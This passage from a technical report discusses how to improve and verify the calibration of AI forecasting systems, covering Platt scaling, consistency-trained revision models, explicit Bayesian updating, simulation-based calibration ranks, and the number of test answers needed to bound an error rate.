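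A correction learned from old questions helps only if the model makes the same kind of mistake on new ones, and models that are already well calibrated gain almost nothing from it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the correction lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained ones. Murphy found no clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found that Platt scaling made the Brier score 1.7% worse for GPT-5.1 with web search.

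### Does explicit reasoning improve forecasts?

Some of the best forecasting systems break questions down. Cassi's system generates sub-questions before it searches. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses a supervising model to reconcile separate forecasts and then applies statistical calibration. Both systems combine several techniques, so their scores don't measure the effect of any one technique.

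Yuan and colleagues come closer to doing so. For each question, a language model wrote related ones, such as the opposite outcome, the full list of alternatives, and easier or harder versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts and their reasoning together and revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and discouraged large changes. They tested the smaller model on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published after its release.

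| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency among alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% |
| Untrained language model that reconciles forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed every inconsistency, one made forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate, so consistency was not what made forecasts accurate. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The useful information was apparently in the reasoning, which could include a fact that GPT-5.1 had found while researching one question but missed on another. Simply asking the original question ten times and averaging the answers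 gave about two-thirds of the full gain.

Murphy tested something nearer to the systems in this field, an explicit application of Bayes' rule. The forecasting agent normally searches the web in steps and revises its probability by its own judgement. In the alternative version, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then if it were not. A formula turns the two ratings into a likelihood ratio:

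$$\frac{r_{\text{yes}} + 0.5}{r_{\text{no}} + 0.5}$$

Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 2.4, which moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.71. But if five searches return much the same news, multiplying five such ratios gives odds of about 85 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. Murphy therefore raised the ratios to a power below 1, which is similar to the remedy for false theories that Jewson reviewed. A power of 0.35 lowers the probability after five searches to 0.83.

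On 80 questions, the best explicit version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index with a calibration error of 0.103. The agent's own judgement did better, scoring 70.4 with an error of 0.083, while using no search results scored 63.1. In one explicit version, the best power was zero, which means ignoring the evidence. Murphy chose each power on the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the explicit method. This was a direct test of explicit updating on real events, and the formula was correct, but the numbers that the language model put into it were not good enough. The ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might rate evidence better.

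### Simulated data and the rank of the truth

Simulated data can show whether a system computed the posterior correctly, but real outcomes can't, because a correct posterior can still be wrong about the world. In small problems with a known exact posterior, researchers compare it with the system's answer, as Deleu and colleagues did for causal graphs. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) did this with two language models. Dixon added up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, such as "urgent review" and "immediate escalation", and learned a correction from some of the simulated cases. On the other cases, the corrected probabilities closely matched the exact posteriors, although changing the order of the evidence still affected the results. Dixon recommends withholding an answer outside the range of cases on which the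 method has passed such tests.

Simulation-based calibration works even when nobody can compute the exact posterior. Suppose a network estimates the strength of a tug-of-war player from match results. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a true strength from the prior.
2. Simulate match results for a player of that strength.
3. Give only the results to the network and draw, say, nine strengths from the posterior it returns.
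4. Count how many of the nine are below the true strength.

The count, from 0 to 9, is the rank of the true strength. If the network's posterior is exact, the true strength and the nine draws all come from the same distribution, given the match results. The true strength is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so each rank should occur about 100 times in 1,000 repetitions.

Departures from that pattern help identify the fault. If the network is overconfident, its draws bunch together and the truth falls outside them too often. For a bell-shaped posterior with half the correct spread, the truth would rank lowest or highest about 48% of the time instead of 20%. A posterior that is too wide makes the middle ranks too common, and one that is systematically too low makes the high ranks too common.

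A network that ignored the match results and always returned the prior would pass the test, because the true values are also drawn from the prior. Such a network resembles the spam filter that gives 0.6 for every message. The test also can't show whether the model fits the world, since the model under test generates the data. A helpdesk program that wrongly assumes calls are independent will be tested only on simulated calls that are independent. This is why the test, used alone, missed nearly all the errors that Xu, Zeng and colleagues planted. It is a good test for the amortized networks and samplers described earlier, but a pass doesn't justify relying on their answers about real data.

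### What 299 correct answers can establish

Suppose developers claim that when their system is at least 99% sure, it is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of *n* independent answers without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

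Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1% takes 299 test answers, all correct. If one is wrong, it takes 473. With no mistakes, an error limit of 5% needs only 59 answers, but a limit of 0.1%, which might suit a guardrail against serious harm, needs 2,995.

A good system can easily fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, it has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. Only highly confident answers count, so if the system is that confident on one question in five, the developers need about 1,500 questions with known answers.

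The answers must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. If 299 questions all depend on the result of one election, they are closer to one test than to 299. Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes because each was scored at several dates, and forecasts of one share price at three dates tend to be right or wrong together.

Existing forecasting tests provide little evidence about claims at this level. Murphy's agent can't submit a probability above 0.98 or below 0.02. Even if the superforecasters had been confident and right on all 57 of their market questions, that would be too few for the 5% limit. Most interesting events are uncertain, and a good forecaster should seldom be 99% sure of them, so this is not a criticism of ForecastBench. But a high place on the leaderboard is not evidence that a system's near-certain claims are safe to act on.

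### New kinds of question

The calculation applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 299. Suppose a system passes on questions about approved medicines, and its users then start asking about experimental compounds. If these make up 10% of later questions and the system is confidently wrong on 30% of them, its overall error rate is at least 3%. Testing it on another thousand questions about approved medicines would not have revealed this.

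Calibration often fails to carry over to new kinds of questions, as it did when Damani and colleagues tested their model outside its training domain. Questions picked because the system fails on them are not a random sample. Testing on each new kind of question helps if someone recognizes that the kind is new and has the answers.

### Claims that nobody ever checks

Some claims can never be checked against a known answer. If a guardrail blocks an action because of a 30% risk of harm, nobody finds out what the action would have done. Questions about a person's intentions, or about what would have happened under another policy, can't be checked either. An explicit layer depends on these latent variables, and Scientist AI is supposed to judge them.

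Researchers can use similar claims that someone eventually settled, for example by asking about the guilt of defendants in old trials and comparing the answers with DNA evidence that emerged later. But trials with surviving DNA are not a random sample, so 299 correct answers about them would not bound the error rate for other trials. Recent forecasts have a milder form of this bias. "Will the minister resign before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a test in 2026 that used only resolved questions would make a model that predicts resignations look better than it is.
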